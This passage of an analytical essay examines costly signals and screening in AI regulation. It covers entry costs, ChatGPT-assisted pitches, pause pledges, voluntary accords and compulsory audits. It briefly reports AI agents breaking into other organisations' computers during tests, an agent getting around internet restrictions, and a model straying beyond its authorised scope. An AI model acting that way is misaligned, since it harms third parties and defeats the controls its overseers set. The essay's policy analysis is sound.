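The clearest test of an entry cost comes from an Indonesian programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. The government cannot observe a family's income directly, so it tests eligibility with about 30 questions on things like the family's house and possessions. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, compared two ways of using this test across 400 villages. In half of them, officials listed likely families, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed. In the other half, families had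 to travel to a registration site, wait in line and apply. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and travel.

Families enrolled through applications consumed 21% less per person than those enrolled automatically, so requiring applications directed money to poorer people. The estimate falls to 11%, and is no longer statistically significant, when the researchers compare villages only with others in the same area. When they add families from a later survey, the estimate is 18% to 19% and is significant with or without that restriction. Among the poorest 5%, 16% of families received the benefit where they had to apply, compared with 7% where they did not. In the richer half, 1% received it where they had to apply, compared with 2.5% where they did not.

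This was largely because richer families expected to fail the test and did not apply, as Tetenov's theory of entry costs would suggest. At meetings before registration, organisers explained that the programme was for the very poor, gave examples of the questions and warned that officials would check the answers. Alatas and colleagues regard these meetings as part of the treatment, because people who would fail a test can choose to stay away only if they know roughly what it measures.

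The decision to apply also revealed information that the test missed. Among families with similar possessions, those who applied tended to be poorer. In a simulation that gave everyone the test, the families selected were richer on average than those selected through the application process. An application process might similarly help an AI regulator if developers have doubts about their systems that a test cannot detect.

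A greater burden did not improve the results. The researchers varied the distance to the registration site at random, and longer journeys reduced applications from rich and poor families alike. This fits the earlier worked example, where the regulator learned as much from a fee of 31 as from one of 89. Even the smaller burden kept some of the intended people away, since only about 60% of the very poor applied.

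A cost this small would probably not deter a company. A family with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of passing if it applied. Ignoring the delay in payment, that chance was worth about $28, far more than the $1.70 it cost the average household to apply. Many families still did not apply, perhaps because they cared little about later payments or thought their chances were even lower. A company with billions of dollars at stake would do the calculation more carefully. The payment was also no larger for wealthier families, whereas approval may be worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one.

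### Pitches written with ChatGPT

The earlier model of AI-assisted signals predicted that AI help could make good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested this prediction on job applications and requests for business funding. In 2023, they recruited 343 people to write pitches, some as job candidates and the rest as entrepreneurs. Each person wrote two pitches in a field they had worked in and two in a field they had not. In each field, they wrote one pitch unaided and could use ChatGPT for the other. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience then estimated how likely it was that each writer was an expert. These evaluators knew whether the writer had been allowed to use ChatGPT for the pitch.

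Access to ChatGPT improved the pitches but made them more alike. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that access increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became 6% to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. On average, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT instead helped the experts much more, and evaluators became more accurate. One possible reason is that experts who struggle with general English may still know the English terms of their own trade, and can use them to get better results from ChatGPT. The effect of AI on a signal therefore depends on whom it helps more, which also decided whether safety reports remained informative in the earlier example.

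The pitches were poor evidence of expertise even without AI. Across the whole experiment, evaluators judged a pitch more than 80% likely to come from an expert 734 times, and 46% of those pitches came from non-experts. According to the counts in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the evaluators' average squared error was about 0.30 with or without ChatGPT. Giving every pitch a 50% chance would have reduced the error to 0.25. The estimated increase of 4% to 9% comes from regressions that adjust for differences between writers and between evaluators, and the unadjusted averages barely differ.

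All the writers wrote the unaided pitch first, so the version written with ChatGPT was also a second draft. The participants were online workers who were paid about $12 an hour and used 2023 tools. The study is therefore a reason to be cautious about written safety reports, especially if a careless developer gets more help from AI than a careful one. It has little bearing on tests in which evaluators observe the AI system directly.

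### Four kinds of costly signal

AI developers have made many promises and sacrifices outside any formal test. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a way to classify such signals. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will bring the sender a political, reputational or financial loss if it does not follow through. The four kinds of costly signal differ in when the sender bears the loss. The last column of the table shows how the reasoning of the earlier models applies to each kind.

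| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples from AI | What a careless developer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models | Make the promise, then break it if the penalty is small |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing and registration, or large investments in test facilities | Pay, if approval is worth enough to it |
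| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Stop paying once it has what it wanted |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Pay, but recover less if it makes no use of the results |

The last kind comes closest to satisfying the single-crossing condition without help from the evaluator. A developer that wants to find faults in its models benefits from being able to interpret them, so the investment costs it less. The other three depend on a penalty, an accurate test or continued checking.

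CSET also studied how private companies release large language models. In one well-known case, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022 and released it only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had come out. The delay can be read as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous. A developer interested only in profit would have had less reason to wait, but it might still have done so if its product was unreliable or too expensive to run, and outsiders could not easily have told the difference. Nobody knew then how large the market would be, so the sacrifice may have looked smaller to Anthropic than it does now.

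### A pledge to pause

Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a case of tying hands. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A careless developer may lose less than a careful one by making a pledge it can withdraw. Suppose two developers pledge to pause if they lack adequate safeguards, and either would lose 100 by pausing. The careful developer sees a 10% chance that it will have to pause, and the careless one sees a 40% chance. If a developer would lose only 20 in reputation by breaking the pledge, the careless developer plans to break it and expects to lose 8, while the careful developer plans to keep it and expects to lose 10. If breaking the pledge meant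 losing more than 100, the careless developer would keep it too and expect to lose 40, so the pledge could separate the two.

While the pledge stood, it cost Anthropic little unless it changed what the company did. Dropping it spared Anthropic a possible future expense and left anyone who had relied on it with less protection. Observers can infer little about the company's motives from the change, because a careless developer would drop such a pledge to save money, while a careful one might drop it believing that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

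Brundage argues that outsiders should be able to see signs of a change in a developer's plans early enough to respond. Anthropic's change was public, so it met part of this standard. Brundage also warns that a convincing signal may require a developer to give up flexibility it is unwilling to lose.

### Pauses and a withdrawn release

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August.

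These pauses used time and computing power that both companies could have spent on new products. But they came after each company discovered that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. A careless developer might also pause then, to avoid lawsuits, repair its security or satisfy investigators. Details of the pause, such as whether the developer fixed the underlying fault before resuming, would therefore be stronger evidence than the decision to pause.

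In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI also said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

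A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company gave up revenue because of a test result, which is what a regulator would want a failed test to cause. A careless developer might never have run the test, or might have released the model anyway.

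Profit could still explain the decision. If releasing a model early is worth $5 billion but carries a 10% chance of an incident that would cost $100 billion, a developer that cares only about money will withdraw it. OpenAI had particular reason to avoid an incident at the time. The day after news of the withdrawal, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

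By December, OpenAI had published a system card for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. How much its test results should reassure outsiders depends partly on whether OpenAI discarded GPT-6.1 or retrained it until it passed.

Developers with different views of the risks have also taken similar steps. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Around the same time, he said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). An observer could not have told from the delays alone which company held which view.

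### Promises that rivals can match

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman pledged to match the commitment.

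The pledge was easy for both companies to make but is harder to keep, because evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets or find something embarrassing. A careless developer could make the same promise as its rival to avoid looking worse, then limit what the evaluators could see. A careful developer would also have selfish reasons to make it, since access for evaluators might reassure customers and reduce the demand for stricter laws. Once both companies had made the promise, outsiders had to judge them by how they carried it out.

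OpenAI's agreements with evaluators in November were real progress, though their terms were narrower than Altman had promised, and Apollo's four months of work could not have been finished by December. Because the arrangement is voluntary, OpenAI also has a say in who evaluates it, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Its evaluators have more to lose from a harsh report than auditors assigned by a regulator, though this does not show that they are biased.

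Brundage also suggests making such promises costly to break by rewarding whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report false claims. One of his examples is a company that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. Outside evaluators might miss this, but an employee could know about it. The rewards would make deception riskier without adding to the burden on honest developers. Brundage adds that the scheme would need careful design to avoid encouraging people to leak sensitive technology or create the misconduct they report.

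Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though President Trump described it as "morally binding".

Signing the accord cost almost nothing, and even a careless company would have had good reason to do it. Such a company could gain the administration's goodwill, avoid being the only one to refuse and perhaps weaken the case for binding rules. The accord therefore gave no way to tell the signatories apart. The companies would face real costs only if they hired auditors with the power to report unwelcome findings. The government took the first public step after the signing in October, when Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence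 Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

Online privacy seals began similarly. According to Edelman, trustworthy companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to the regulation that the US Federal Trade Commission was threatening. The commission endorsed private seals in 1999, and TRUSTe only later began to certify sites with more controversial practices. People already doubted voluntary promises about AI before the accord. In 2024, Brundage judged that an earlier set of White House commitments had not achieved credibility, because the public still distrusted AI and policymakers wanted to go further.

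### Audits that every developer must pay for

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 makes audits compulsory for the AI developers it covers. Careful and careless developers must both pay for them, so a developer cannot show that it is careful by agreeing to pay. Developers can avoid the expense only by leaving the market, and a careless one that expects large profits may be the last to leave.

The results of a compulsory audit can still help customers distinguish between developers. Suppose five developers each pay $2 million for an audit. If all five get a clean report, a customer who knows only this has no more reason to trust one than another. If the auditors find serious faults at two of them, the customer has reason to trust those two less, provided that careless developers are more likely to have such faults and that the auditors report them.

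Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and plants that failed to submit one risked closure. Yet under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for the air pollutant mentioned earlier, while the engineers found that 59% of readings exceeded it. Audits remained compulsory under the new system, but the reports became much more accurate and the plants reduced their pollution. What Illinois learns from its audits will also depend on who selects and pays the auditors, whether anyone checks their work, and what happens to a developer that gets a bad report.
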